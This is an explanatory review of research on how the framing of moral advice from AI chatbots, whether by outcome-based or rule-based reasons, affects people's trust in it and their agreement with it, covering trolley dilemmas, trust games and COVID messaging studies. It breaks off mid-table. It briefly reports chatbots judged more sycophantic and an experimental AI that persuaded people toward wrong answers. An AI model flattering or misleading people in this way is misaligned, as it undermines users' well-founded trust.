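# How the Framing of an AI's Moral Reasoning Affects Whether People Accept Its Advice

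## What changes when only the framing of moral advice changes?

When people ask AI chatbots moral questions, the answer usually includes a recommendation and a reason for it. Quite different reasons can support the same recommendation. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether the choice of reason affects how much people trust the AI, how much they agree with it, or whether they do what it recommends. They draw on older research about human advisers and on a long dispute in moral philosophy over whether the rightness of an act depends only on its results.

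A research vignette in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) describes someone whose close friend has spent months on a creative project and eagerly asks for an honest opinion. The work is mediocre and unlikely to succeed. If this person asked a chatbot what to do, it might answer, "Tell her the truth. If you praise the project, she will put another year into something that won't work, and the disappointment will be worse then." Or it might answer, "Tell her the truth. She asked for your honest opinion, and you owe a friend honesty when she asks for it."

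Both answers give the same verdict, which is the recommendation without the reasons for it. The answer about the wasted year gives an outcome-based reason, one based on results. Philosophers call such reasons consequentialist, or utilitarian when the result that counts is everyone's total well-being. The answer about what friends owe each other gives a rule-based reason, one based on a duty, a right or a prohibition. Philosophers call these reasons deontological. Framing here means choosing which kind of reason to give for a verdict.

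Real answers are less clear-cut than this pair. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons that language models give into sixteen types, eight outcome-based and eight rule-based. The outcome-based types include saving the greatest number of lives and saving whoever will contribute most in future. The rule-based types include treating people equally, obeying the law and protecting the vulnerable. Protecting the vulnerable could also be outcome-based, since someone might do it because the vulnerable stand to lose the most. A single answer can also contain both kinds of reasons.

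Either kind of reason can support either verdict. A chatbot could recommend praising the friend's project because encouragement will keep her working until she improves, or because friends have a duty of loyalty. Two verdicts and two kinds of reason make four possible answers, and an experiment that omits some of them can give misleading results.

### The footbridge and the switch

Most experiments on this question use sacrificial dilemmas, invented cases in which harming one person would save several others. Caviola and Greene describe the two best-known ones in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of killing one to save five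 in the switch case but disapprove of it in the footbridge case.

People judge the two cases differently partly because the man on the bridge is a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the sidetrack is a side effect. People also object more when someone causes the harm in a physically direct way, which psychologists call personal force. Caviola and Greene report a study in which 31% approved of pushing the man by hand, but 59% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by hitting a switch. Neither moral theory, applied strictly, predicts the usual pattern. Bartels (2008) pointed out that a broad rule against intentional killing might condemn both acts, while counting lives alone would permit both.

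The same split appears in less famous cases. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, asked 1,008 people in the United Kingdom for their own view before showing them any advice. 70% favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect, as in redirecting poisonous gas from a hospital room holding several people to a room holding one. When the death was the means of saving others, as in smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers do not find the people hiding in a cellar, 42% favoured it and 46% opposed it. Participants therefore already have opinions about the verdict when they enter an experiment, and those opinions vary with the details of the case.

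Researchers like these dilemmas because the facts are fixed, there are only two verdicts, and each verdict has a natural reason. The natural reason to push is that five lives outweigh one, and the natural reason to refuse is that killing is wrong. This pairing causes trouble because a rule-based argument for pushing sounds strained, so few experimenters write one, and many label the verdicts themselves by moral theory. For example, Francis and McNabb, in *Moral decision-making during COVID-19*, count a "yes" to pushing the stranger as characteristically utilitarian, whatever the participant's reason.

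It is also unclear how far results from trolley problems apply to everyday dilemmas, such as those about friends and their projects. Trolley problems give researchers control, but *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) notes that they lack the narrative detail and personal stakes of everyday dilemmas. Small, low-stakes dilemmas arguably preoccupy most people most of the time, according to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022), and researchers have studied them less because they are less clear-cut.

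### Four things that "accepting advice" can mean

Experiments on moral advice measure at least four different things, and a single experiment often covers only one or two of them.

Trust in the adviser is an attitude, which Myers and Everett measured with one question about how trustworthy the adviser seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

People may agree with a verdict because they already held that view, rather than because of the adviser. Myers and Everett had already recorded each participant's own judgement, so they could score how closely the advice matched it.

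An adviser's influence is the change it causes in a person's own judgement. Researchers can measure this by asking the same person before and after the advice, or by giving opposite advice to randomly chosen groups and comparing their judgements. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used the second method in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They showed the footbridge case to 1,269 people and asked for a judgement only after the advice. Among people who read advice from ChatGPT with an argument attached, 70% thought pushing was right when the advice favoured it, against 27% when the advice opposed it. The 43-point gap is a fair measure of influence on the group, though it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

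Behaviour is what people go on to do, such as telling the friend or keeping quiet. Researchers seldom observe this and mostly rely on what people report. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and afterwards reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

Myers and Everett measure willingness to adopt advice by asking how willing participants would be to trust the adviser "on other issues", which is closer to trust than to behaviour. Willingness also depends on what the adviser is for. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), people could choose one of three AI advisers for each of a set of hypothetical tasks, or turn all three down. They turned all three down in 12% of choices about whom to consult, and in 38% of choices about which adviser could act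 on their behalf.

Measures of trust and reliance can change separately. Research on AI-assisted decisions usually treats trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as behaviour, a distinction that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out. People can trust a source without relying on it. In an interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students considered their human instructors and teaching assistants highly credible but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent.

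People also rely on advice from sources they don't much trust. In the footbridge experiment, participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority at 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 6, and rated a source described only as "a moral advisor" at 2.91. The same advice swayed both groups to a similar degree, with no statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues think that being stuck in a moral dilemma is unpleasant and that any advice offers a way out. This is their interpretation of the ratings, and there are more ordinary explanations. Someone might doubt an adviser in general but still find this recommendation right, or might have nobody else to ask.

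It may also be hard to form well-founded trust in a moral adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that had argued for the wrong answer every time. The AI persuaded participants 48% of the time when they got no feedback, but only 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Moral advice can rarely be checked against a known correct answer, so people may never discover that an adviser is bad.

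This limits what findings about trust can show. For example, evidence that people distrust advisers who argue from the greater good does not establish that they are less likely to follow those advisers' advice.

### Same facts, or different considerations?

The word "framing" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is describing the same outcomes in different terms, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981) famously tested in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another group saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance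 that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option, even though saving 200 of the 600 is the same outcome as losing 400.

This is equivalence framing, which presents the same information in different words. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes it from emphasis framing, in which a speaker emphasizes different considerations. For example, a speaker can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. A person who would allow the rally after hearing about free speech, but forbid it after hearing about safety, has given weight to the consideration she heard about. Because free speech and safety are different considerations, she has not contradicted herself as people do in the disease problem.

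Outcome-based and rule-based reasons differ in this second way. "She will waste a year" and "you owe her honesty" are different claims, because either could be true while the other is false. The first is a forecast that events could refute, while no forecast bears on whether friends owe each other honesty. So the choice between the two reasons is emphasis framing, and no experiment can swap one for the other and leave all of the content unchanged. Asking whether moral framing works "independent of content" can only sensibly mean asking whether it works when the verdict is held fixed.

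Even when the verdict is fixed, an outcome-based reason can add new facts. The footbridge story already states that five people will live if one dies, so an adviser who cites the five lives adds no information. But in the case of the friend's project, the chatbot's forecast of a wasted year is new information, and a reader might respond to the forecast itself rather than to the type of reasoning. An experimenter can address this by including the forecast in the case description, so that every participant reads it.

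Francis and McNabb cite research in which people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas worded in terms of "lives saved" than to those worded in terms of "lives lost". An outcome-based reason has to be phrased one way or the other, so a study of emphasis framing can unintentionally introduce equivalence framing too. If an experiment compares a single outcome-based sentence with a single rule-based one, researchers can't tell whether the kind of reason or the particular wording caused any difference. Testing several versions of each sentence would help separate the two.

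The distinction also affects how worrying a framing effect is. It is hard to defend choosing differently because "200 saved" has been reworded as "400 dead", but it is often sensible to respond to a consideration one had overlooked. Druckman points to experiments by Nelson, Oxley and their colleagues in which people seemed to weigh the considerations in a frame deliberately, rather than simply absorb whichever came to mind most easily. If people accepted advice more often when it gave rule-based reasons, that alone would not show that they had been manipulated.

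### Three ways to run the experiment

Many of the best-known studies change the verdict and the reason together. In the first study by Myers and Everett, the adviser who endorsed the sacrifice always appealed to the greater good and to better consequences overall, while the adviser who rejected it always said that killing is "just wrong" and that the duty not to kill holds even when killing would do good. This design can show how people respond to a utilitarian adviser's verdict and reason combined, but it can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other, because no adviser refused the sacrifice on grounds of outcomes or endorsed it on grounds of duty. Myers and Everett did adjust their results for how far each participant already agreed with the advice. That addresses the worry that people merely trust whoever agrees with them, but it doesn't separate the two effects.

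A fixed-verdict study keeps the recommendation the same and changes only the reason. Tamar Kreps gives an example in *making moral arguments*, her summary of experiments she ran with Benoît Monin, written for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. One speaker opposes the death penalty because it costs too much and there is no evidence that it prevents crime. Another opposes it because nobody has the right to end a criminal's life and because executing innocent people by mistake is an intolerable injustice. In some versions, the speaker gives no reason.

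Two details matter when comparing these experiments with others. Kreps and Monin asked how moral, committed and authentic the speaker seemed, which is closer to trust than to any other measure of acceptance, but not the same as trust. And in one of their studies, which used statements from real State of the Union addresses, the topic changed along with the reason. The example of an outcome-based passage was about health insurance, and the example of a rule-based one was about the wages of the working poor.

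The remaining design compares advice that has a reason with advice that has none. Krügel and colleagues took two answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, one for sacrificing a life and one against. They made a second version of each by deleting the argument and keeping the sentence of advice word for word. This isolates the effect of including an argument, but it was not meant to show whether a rule or an outcome makes the better argument. Even if the two versions had the same effect, the kind of reason could still matter, because people who read only "don't push him" can easily supply a reason of their own.

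An invented example shows how much the choice of design matters. Suppose that four groups of users each receive one of the four possible answers to a moral question, and that acceptance is the share who say they will follow it. These numbers are made up:

| | Rule-based reason | Outcome-based reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict A | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Verdict B | 0.48 | 0.46 |

A rule-based reason raises acceptance compared with an outcome-based one by 0.08 for verdict A and 0.02 for verdict B, an average of 0.05. Acceptance is higher for verdict A than for verdict B by 0.14 when the reason is rule-based and 0.08 when it is outcome-based, an average of 0.11.

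Now suppose a researcher runs only two of the groups, verdict A with an outcome-based reason and verdict B with a rule-based reason. A footbridge study does this if A is "push" and B is "refuse". The result is 0.54 − 0.48 = 0.06 in favour of the outcome-based adviser. This does not show that people prefer outcome-based reasons, because the rule-based reason did better under both verdicts. The 0.06 is the effect of the verdict minus the effect of the reason, 0.11 − 0.05, and the researcher cannot work out either effect from the difference alone. The same 0.06 would appear if the verdict had an effect of 0.06 and the reason had none, or if the verdict had an effect of 0.30 and the rule-based reason 0.24. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate of the difference more precise but would not separate the two effects.

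The table also shows why researchers should not generalise from a fixed-verdict study to other verdicts. A researcher who used only verdict A would report an effect of 0.08, and one who used only verdict B would report 0.02. Each result would be correct only for the verdict tested.

Park and colleagues gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas and three AI advisers built around each person's answers to a values questionnaire. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from a competing value. The third argued from the person's own values but recommended the opposite option. When asked which adviser they would consult, people chose the third, which shared only their reasons, more often than the second, which shared only their decision, by 10.1 percentage points.

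Most of that gap came from the advisers' decisions, although on its own it suggests that people care a great deal about shared reasons. Comparisons with the adviser who shared both the person's reasons and their decision separate the two effects. An adviser gained 1.9 points by sharing the person's reasons when the decision was held fixed, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but lost 8.3 points by sharing the person's decision when the reasons were held fixed. Unexpectedly, people leaned towards the adviser who argued against the option their values favoured.

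The study by Park and colleagues only partly matches the invented table. They varied which value the adviser appealed to, such as caring for a friend or succeeding at work, rather than whether the adviser appealed to rules or outcomes. They also had no adviser who shared neither the decision nor the reasons. The fourth cell is therefore empty, and nobody can tell from their data whether shared reasons would have counted for more when the adviser recommended the opposite option.

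## Are advisers who argue from outcomes trusted less than those who argue from rules?

Psychologists studied this question with human decision-makers before they turned to AI. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) showed 195 Americans the footbridge case and two other people's answers. One person favored pushing the stranger because "it is better to save five lives rather than one", and the other opposed it because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". Participants rated the person who opposed pushing as more moral and more trustworthy, by slightly more than one standard deviation on each scale, which is a large difference for a study of this kind.

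Another 219 people played a trust game with the same two characters. An investor receives some money and decides how much to pass to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the trustee decides how much to give back. The investor gains only if the trustee returns enough, so passing more money suggests more trust. Participants played the investor, with an imaginary 30 cents. They passed 63% of it to the person who refused to push and 40% to the person who would push, and they expected these partners to return 43% and 24% of the money, respectively. When asked whom they would rather play with, 80% chose the one who refused. The researchers then ran the game with real money and found the same preference.

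Agreement explains some of this, since 73% of the players themselves opposed pushing. But players who favoured pushing did not prefer the partner who agreed with them. They rated the two partners about equally, passed them similar amounts, and expected more money back from the one who refused to push. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017.

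Later work suggests that this result does not hold for every dilemma. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) reports a pilot study with 272 people that compared the footbridge case with a dam case, in which flooding a small town would save a larger one. In the footbridge case, participants again put more trust in the person who refused to push, but in the dam case they put more trust in the person who would flood the small town.

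In the main study, 930 people each played eight trust games, and before each game they read how their partner had answered a moral dilemma. The researchers varied five features of the dilemma, including whether the harm was deadly, how many people it would save, and whether it required acting or only standing by. These features had some effect on trust, but the participant's own view had a much larger one. Both those who accepted the sacrifice and those who rejected it put more trust in partners who agreed with them. A weakness of the study is that the researchers excluded about a third of the people they recruited, mostly for failing a comprehension question that the researchers later thought was confusing. Nearly all the results were the same when everyone was included.

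The 2016 players who favoured pushing had shown no such loyalty to their own side. The footbridge dilemma may also be part of the reason, because pushing a man to his death is an unusually brutal way to save lives. Even someone who thinks it right might hesitate to rely on a person who would do it.

### Harming one person and helping strangers

Utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in two ways. It permits instrumental harm, which means hurting one person to help more people. It also requires impartial beneficence, which means giving a stranger's welfare as much weight as a relative's. Most studies of trust have covered only instrumental harm, although many people accept one of these ideas without the other.

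Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, examined both in four studies with 2,086 people. In one story an engineer named Janet has to choose between spending a weekend cheering up her lonely mother and rebuilding houses for families after a flood. In another, a grandmother can use prize money to repair her grandson's car or to buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. The woman in the story either helped her relative and mentioned her duties, or helped the strangers and mentioned bringing more happiness to more people. In the first study, 192 participants rated her on scales from 1 to 7:

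| Average rating | Helped her relative | Helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Good boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Good political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

Participants rated the woman who helped strangers as moral as the woman who helped her family, but a little less trustworthy and much less loyal. They thought she would make a worse friend but a better political leader. Across all four studies, the preference for people who reject the greater good was weaker for impartial helping than for instrumental harm, where it held for every role.

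Myers and Everett describe a study of 23,000 people in 22 countries during the pandemic, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021). Participants had less trust in leaders who endorsed instrumental harm, such as mandatory tracing devices to slow the virus, and more trust in leaders who endorsed impartial beneficence, such as sending medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good rather than to their own citizens first. Participants' behaviour followed the same pattern as their ratings.

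Both positions appeal to the greater good, but one reduced trust and the other increased it, so people do not distrust every appeal to outcomes. Trust depends a great deal on what the speaker wants to do and on whether listeners are looking for a friend or a leader.

### Commitment and predictability

There are two main explanations of why people distrust those who endorse sacrificing one person to save others. The first is that someone who refuses to sacrifice a stranger seems to care about other people and take obligations to them seriously, while someone who would do it might also sacrifice a friend if that would save more people. The second is that people who follow rules are easier to predict. Someone who thinks stealing is always wrong probably won't steal from you, but it is harder to guess what someone will do if they weigh the consequences each time.

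In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, Daniel Kahneman asked Crockett whether people like rule-followers as such or just like trustworthy people. Crockett answered that people can't observe each other's thoughts, so they use moral judgments as evidence of how someone will behave. On this view, a rule-based answer earns trust because people take it as a sign of the speaker's qualities, and any other sign of the same qualities should earn trust too.

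A 2016 result reported by Myers and Everett supports the commitment explanation. People distrusted a utilitarian less if he described the decision as very difficult. He was just as willing to sacrifice someone, so the improvement must have come from what the difficulty suggested about him, perhaps that the victim mattered to him. A chatbot can easily say that a choice is hard without changing what it recommends, but it is unclear whether people would take this as a sign of concern from a machine.

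In another dilemma from the same research, an injured soldier who faces capture and torture asks a comrade to kill him. According to Bostyn and colleagues, participants trusted people who favoured the mercy killing more than people who would leave the soldier behind. Following a rigid rule against killing would be more predictable, but it would mean ignoring the soldier's wishes. Pizarro similarly said in a Cornell University press release carried by Newswise that people like others who keep to moral rules because the rules tend to emphasise respect for other people's wishes, "not because they are sticklers for the letter of the law".

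The evidence for predictability is more recent. Myers and Everett cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2021), whose participants saw utilitarians as less predictable and less moral than people who followed rules. When the researchers made the utilitarians seem more predictable, the difference disappeared. Walker and colleagues (2021) found that people prefer a predictable wrongdoer to an unpredictable one. Commitment alone can't easily explain these results, since being predictable doesn't make a wrongdoer caring.

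The two explanations are compatible, since people may well want partners who are both caring and predictable, but they lead to different expectations about AI. If people distrust utilitarians because they fear betrayal, they might worry less about a chatbot, which is not a friend or business partner in the usual sense. If they mainly want predictability, a chatbot that weighs consequences should bother them about as much as a person who does.

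### Human and artificial moral advisers

Myers and Everett made the most direct comparison, in four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first study, participants received advice on two sacrificial dilemmas, one in which the death was a means of saving others and one in which it was a side effect. Some participants saw only human advisers and others saw only AI advisers. Each participant saw one adviser endorse the sacrifice and a different one reject it.

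The utilitarian advisers cited the greater good, and the others cited the duty not to kill. Myers and Everett wanted the two justifications to be equally long and to appeal equally to ethics, so that better writing would not make either adviser seem more thoughtful.

Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, even when both gave identical advice. They were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice than a human's. Researchers call this kind of preference algorithm aversion. Participants still tended to rate the AI advisers above the middle of the trust scale.

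The kind of advice had no significant overall effect on trust (p = .413). But participants trusted the utilitarian adviser less than the one who argued from rules when the death was a means, and more when it was a side effect.

Most participants approved of the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas, so they may have trusted the utilitarian adviser there only because the adviser agreed with them. After Myers and Everett adjusted for this agreement, the adviser who rejected the sacrifice was trusted more in both types of dilemma.

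Adjusting for whether people agree with an adviser can reverse a result. Suppose, in a hypothetical study, that 70% of people favour a sacrifice and 30% oppose it. They rate their trust at 5 for an adviser they agree with and 3 for one they disagree with, and everyone adds 0.3 for the adviser who refuses to kill. The utilitarian adviser's average is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4, and the other adviser's is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 = 3.9. The utilitarian adviser scores higher only because more people agree with him. After adjusting for agreement, the other adviser scores 0.3 higher.

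The remaining preference in the real data was small. In the adjusted analysis, the standardised coefficient for the kind of advice was 0.09 in both types of dilemma, while the coefficient for agreement was 0.48 in the side-effect cases and 0.58 in the means cases. An adviser could therefore gain far more trust by agreeing with people than by refusing to endorse harm.

The second study had 1,030 participants and added impartial beneficence, using Janet's choice and a choice between donating to an effective charity abroad and helping a child at a local school get a guide dog. Before any adjustment, participants trusted the utilitarian advisers less, both when they endorsed instrumental harm and when they endorsed impartial beneficence. Myers and Everett had thought that endorsing impartial beneficence might raise trust in an adviser, as it had for political leaders, because both roles call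 for fairness towards everyone. It did not, but many participants disliked the advice itself, and only 22% would have put strangers first themselves. After Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement with the advice, the kind of advice no longer made a difference to trust in the impartial beneficence cases, though it still did for instrumental harm.

The wording in this study also blurs the distinction between arguing from rules and arguing from outcomes. The adviser who favoured the guide dog mentioned special duties to people close to us, but also said the gift would give the child a much better quality of life, which is an argument from outcomes. A reader who trusted this adviser could have been responding to the duty, the benefit to the child, or both.

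After the adjustment for agreement, endorsing instrumental harm reduced participants' trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers. This fits the idea that the distrust comes partly from fear of betrayal by a partner, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people were less surprised when an AI recommended the sacrifice.

### Consistency and the expectation that AI is utilitarian

In their last two studies, Myers and Everett changed the details of a dilemma to see how people react when an adviser's recommendation changes too. In Study 3a, 189 people read three versions of the case about smothering a baby to hide from soldiers. In the original, the baby would be smothered by hand and five other people were hiding. One variant replaced the hand with a pillow, which ought to be irrelevant, and the other raised the number in hiding to 100. One adviser always opposed the killing, a second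 made an exception when it would save 100 people, and a third made an exception when the weapon was a pillow.

Participants most trusted the adviser who never changed his answer, and least trusted the one who was swayed by the pillow. The researchers had predicted that the adviser who responded to the larger number would be trusted most. However, most participants still thought the killing was wrong when it would save 100 people, so they may not have seen the larger number as a good reason to change one's mind. It is also unclear whether people valued the unchanging adviser's consistency or his refusals, because he always refused.

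Study 3b addressed both problems. Its 377 participants read about James, whose colleagues will die in an explosion unless he kills one of them at random, which would save five others. One variant changed James to Julie, and another raised the number of survivors to about 1,000. There were now four advisers, including one who endorsed the killing every time.

Participants again placed the most trust in the adviser who always refused and the least in the one who changed his answer for Julie. Trust in the adviser who always endorsed the killing did not differ significantly from trust in the one who endorsed it only to save 1,000 people. Consistency seems to help, but the consistent utilitarian was still trusted less than the consistent refuser, so predictability can't fully explain the gap. Turpin and colleagues had found that making utilitarians seem predictable removed the gap altogether,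 and the results may differ because the two teams did this in different ways.

Participants rated these advisers before learning that at least one of them might be an AI. When asked to guess which one was the AI, 48.5% picked the adviser who always endorsed the killing, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four advisers. The largest share, 38.2%, picked the adviser who always refused as the human. In the second study, participants were likewise more surprised when an AI rejected the utilitarian option than when a human did.

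Malle and colleagues (2015), whose work Myers and Everett discuss, found that people blamed a machine less than a human for making a utilitarian choice. They suggested that people might implicitly expect machines to choose this way. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reviews research indicating that people see AI as lacking emotion and an understanding of context. This is a likely source of the expectation, because an adviser without either would presumably have to rely on calculating outcomes.

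Participants in a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, expressed the same idea. One wrote of a robot adviser that "He only sees the end goal," and another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants with a human adviser also raised the conflict between saving lives and keeping to moral principles, but those with the robot more often questioned whether it understood morality at all. Some agreed with the robot's advice but gave it no credit, saying they had their own reasons for agreeing.

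When people don't know who wrote an argument, one based on outcomes could also lose support partly because it makes its author sound like a machine. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications by humans and by language models, guessed the source of each and said how far they agreed. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. They also tended to disagree with cost-benefit calculations, and words such as "lives" and "save" influenced their guesses about the source. This would matter less for chatbot users, who already know that an AI is answering.

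### How far the pattern extends

The preference for human moral advisers over AI extends beyond Britain. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisers more, especially when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to move their own judgments towards the AI's advice.

PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which Zhang and Zhao tested 447 people in a setting closer to ordinary chatbot use. Participants put a moral dilemma to a chatbot, which gave a scripted reply that either accepted a trade-off or refused on principle to cause harm. The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone and whether the dilemma was life-or-death. No single feature was enough to secure trust, and ratings depended on how well tone, moral stance and severity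 fitted together. An average difference between utilitarian and rule-based chatbots could therefore hide quite different reactions to particular conversations.

Some results contradict the idea that people distrust utilitarian advisers. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice*, found that people judged both human and robot advisers more positively when the advice favoured the common good over an individual's life. Young and Monroe (2019), as summarised by Myers and Everett, used a dilemma like the switch case in which either a person or a self-driving car made the decision. People trusted humans more than cars, but they trusted the utilitarian choice more in both cases, and by a similar amount.

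The switch-like result fits the pattern from Myers and Everett's first study, where utilitarian advisers also did better when the death was a side effect. Researchers seem likely to find distrust of utilitarians if they use the footbridge case, but may find the opposite if they use a case where most people approve of the sacrifice. Neither result should be taken as people's general attitude to outcome-based advice.

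Aversion to AI advisers also varies. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used real dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in *The New York Times*, to compare the columnist's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4. The 187 judges, who included MBA students, scholars and clergy, rated the two sources as similarly useful. When they had to choose, 57% preferred the AI's advice.

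People can also favour AI advisers in live conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding what to give. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, and donations did not differ between the two groups. The chatbots had shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. In Myers and Everett's studies, by contrast, human and AI advisers gave the same short justification, so the AI could not win people over by explaining more.

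These findings are easier to reconcile if much of the aversion is to the idea of an AI moral adviser rather than to what AI models write. *A moral Turing test* also suggests this. Its participants had no overall preference for human-written justifications, and favoured machine-written ones in especially hard moral cases, but they judged justifications less favourably when they believed an AI had written them. Cheung's results are harder to explain this way, unless a helpful conversation can outweigh the initial doubt.

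People's preference for an AI also depends on its job. In one study from *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people considered an AI either for making moral decisions or for making sure that others followed existing moral rules. The average preference for AI was 46.9 in the enforcement group and 34.5 in the decision group, where higher numbers meant a stronger preference. When explaining their views, 35% of the enforcement group mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the decision group. The decision group was more likely to say that each moral situation is unique.

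This might give an AI that cites an established rule an advantage over one that weighs consequences for itself. But the study compared the roles an AI might take on, not the reasons it might give for its advice. Someone may be happy for an AI to check expense claims against company policy, yet find "you have a duty to tell her" no more persuasive from a chatbot than from a person.

### The utilitarian adviser also recommends a different act

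In the experiments that supplied reasons, the adviser who argued from outcomes also recommended or chose a different act from the one who argued from rules. Everett and colleagues' utilitarian wanted to push the stranger, and the character Janet either left her mother alone or stayed with her, depending on how she reasoned. Participants may therefore have been reacting to the act rather than the reasoning, and adjusting for agreement doesn't rule this out.

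There is some evidence that the verdict alone affects trust. Bostyn and colleagues told participants only what their partner had decided, and trust still varied with the decision. In Myers and Everett's last two studies, people rated advisers on the pattern of their recommendations and placed the most trust in the one who always advised against killing.

Bostyn and colleagues point out that in nearly all sacrificial dilemmas, the utilitarian option is to act and the rule-based option is to do nothing. People generally judge harm that someone causes by acting more severely than the same harm that someone allows. The difference in trust might therefore come from distrust of anyone who is ready to act, whatever their reasons.

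An adviser could refuse to push the stranger for a purely outcome-based reason, arguing that if people start pushing strangers off bridges, everyone will be afraid to stand near anyone else and more people will suffer. Another adviser could favour pushing because he believes there is a duty to rescue as many people as possible. If people distrust reasoning from outcomes, they should trust the first adviser less than someone who refuses because killing is wrong. If they distrust a readiness to kill, they should trust the first adviser more than the second.

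## When the recommendation stays the same, does the kind of reason change its acceptance?

Researchers can keep the recommendation the same more easily with policies and public health advice than with the footbridge dilemma, because people readily give both kinds of reason for the same policy. Kreps and Monin kept it the same in five experiments, published in 2014, on political opinions and company policies. Speakers cited costs and benefits, cited rights and duties, or gave no reason. Participants rated statements such as "John's attitude about this issue is tied to core moral values and beliefs."

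Speakers who cited costs and benefits seemed to see the issue as less of a moral matter than speakers who cited rights and duties did. In some comparisons, they seemed to see it as less of a moral matter than even speakers who gave no reason. This happened with quotations from State of the Union addresses, though Kreps describes the difference there as slight but reliable in her summary for SPSP. Speakers who cited costs and benefits also seemed less committed to their views and less authentic.

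Kreps and Monin think this is because a moral stance seems to reveal a speaker's core values, which people expect to last when circumstances change. Costs and benefits change, so a speaker who relies on them might take the opposite view next year. This is close to the idea that people distrust utilitarians because they are hard to predict, except that here the speakers could be giving different reasons for the same recommendation.

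Speakers who cited costs and benefits sometimes scored lower than those who gave no reason, so the cost-benefit argument itself seems to count against the speaker. If the only effect were that talk of duty made people seem more principled, the two groups should have scored about the same. Someone who hears only "the death penalty is wrong" may assume that the speaker has a moral reason, and then drop that assumption on hearing about prison budgets.

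But the problem may be budgets rather than outcomes in general. Kreps's examples of outcome-based reasons include the expense of the death penalty and a health insurance plan that "won't add a dime to the deficit". Few people see saving money as a moral aim like saving lives. A chatbot that says "tell her the truth, or she will waste another year" also cites an outcome, but one that shows concern for the friend, so it might seem no less moral than a chatbot that cites a duty of honesty.

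Seeming moral is also different from being persuasive. Kreps advises speakers who want to convey moral conviction to argue from rights and duties, but warns that audiences will then expect them to stick to their position. She also advises against taking a moral stance just to please an audience if the speaker may need to change their mind. None of this shows whether listeners are more likely to agree with the speaker or follow the recommendation.

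### The same health advice for different reasons

In March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2020), in *The effectiveness of moral messages on public health behavioral intentions*, showed 1,032 Americans a message urging them to keep their distance from others. The message gave a rule-based reason, an outcome-based reason, a reason based on virtue (what a good person would do), or no moral reason. Participants then said how likely they were to wash their hands, avoid gatherings, isolate themselves and share the message.

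Frias-Navarro, Pascual-Soler and colleagues (2021), in *COVID–19. Effect of Moral Messages to Persuade the Population*, repeated the experiment in Spain, Chile and Colombia with closely matching messages. Each one looked like a Facebook post by a university professor, told people to stay home, and added that "We all need to do this, no matter how difficult it is". Only the next part differed:

| Kind of reason | Wording |
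|---|---|
| Rule-based | "It is our duty and responsibility to protect our families, friends, and neighbors" |
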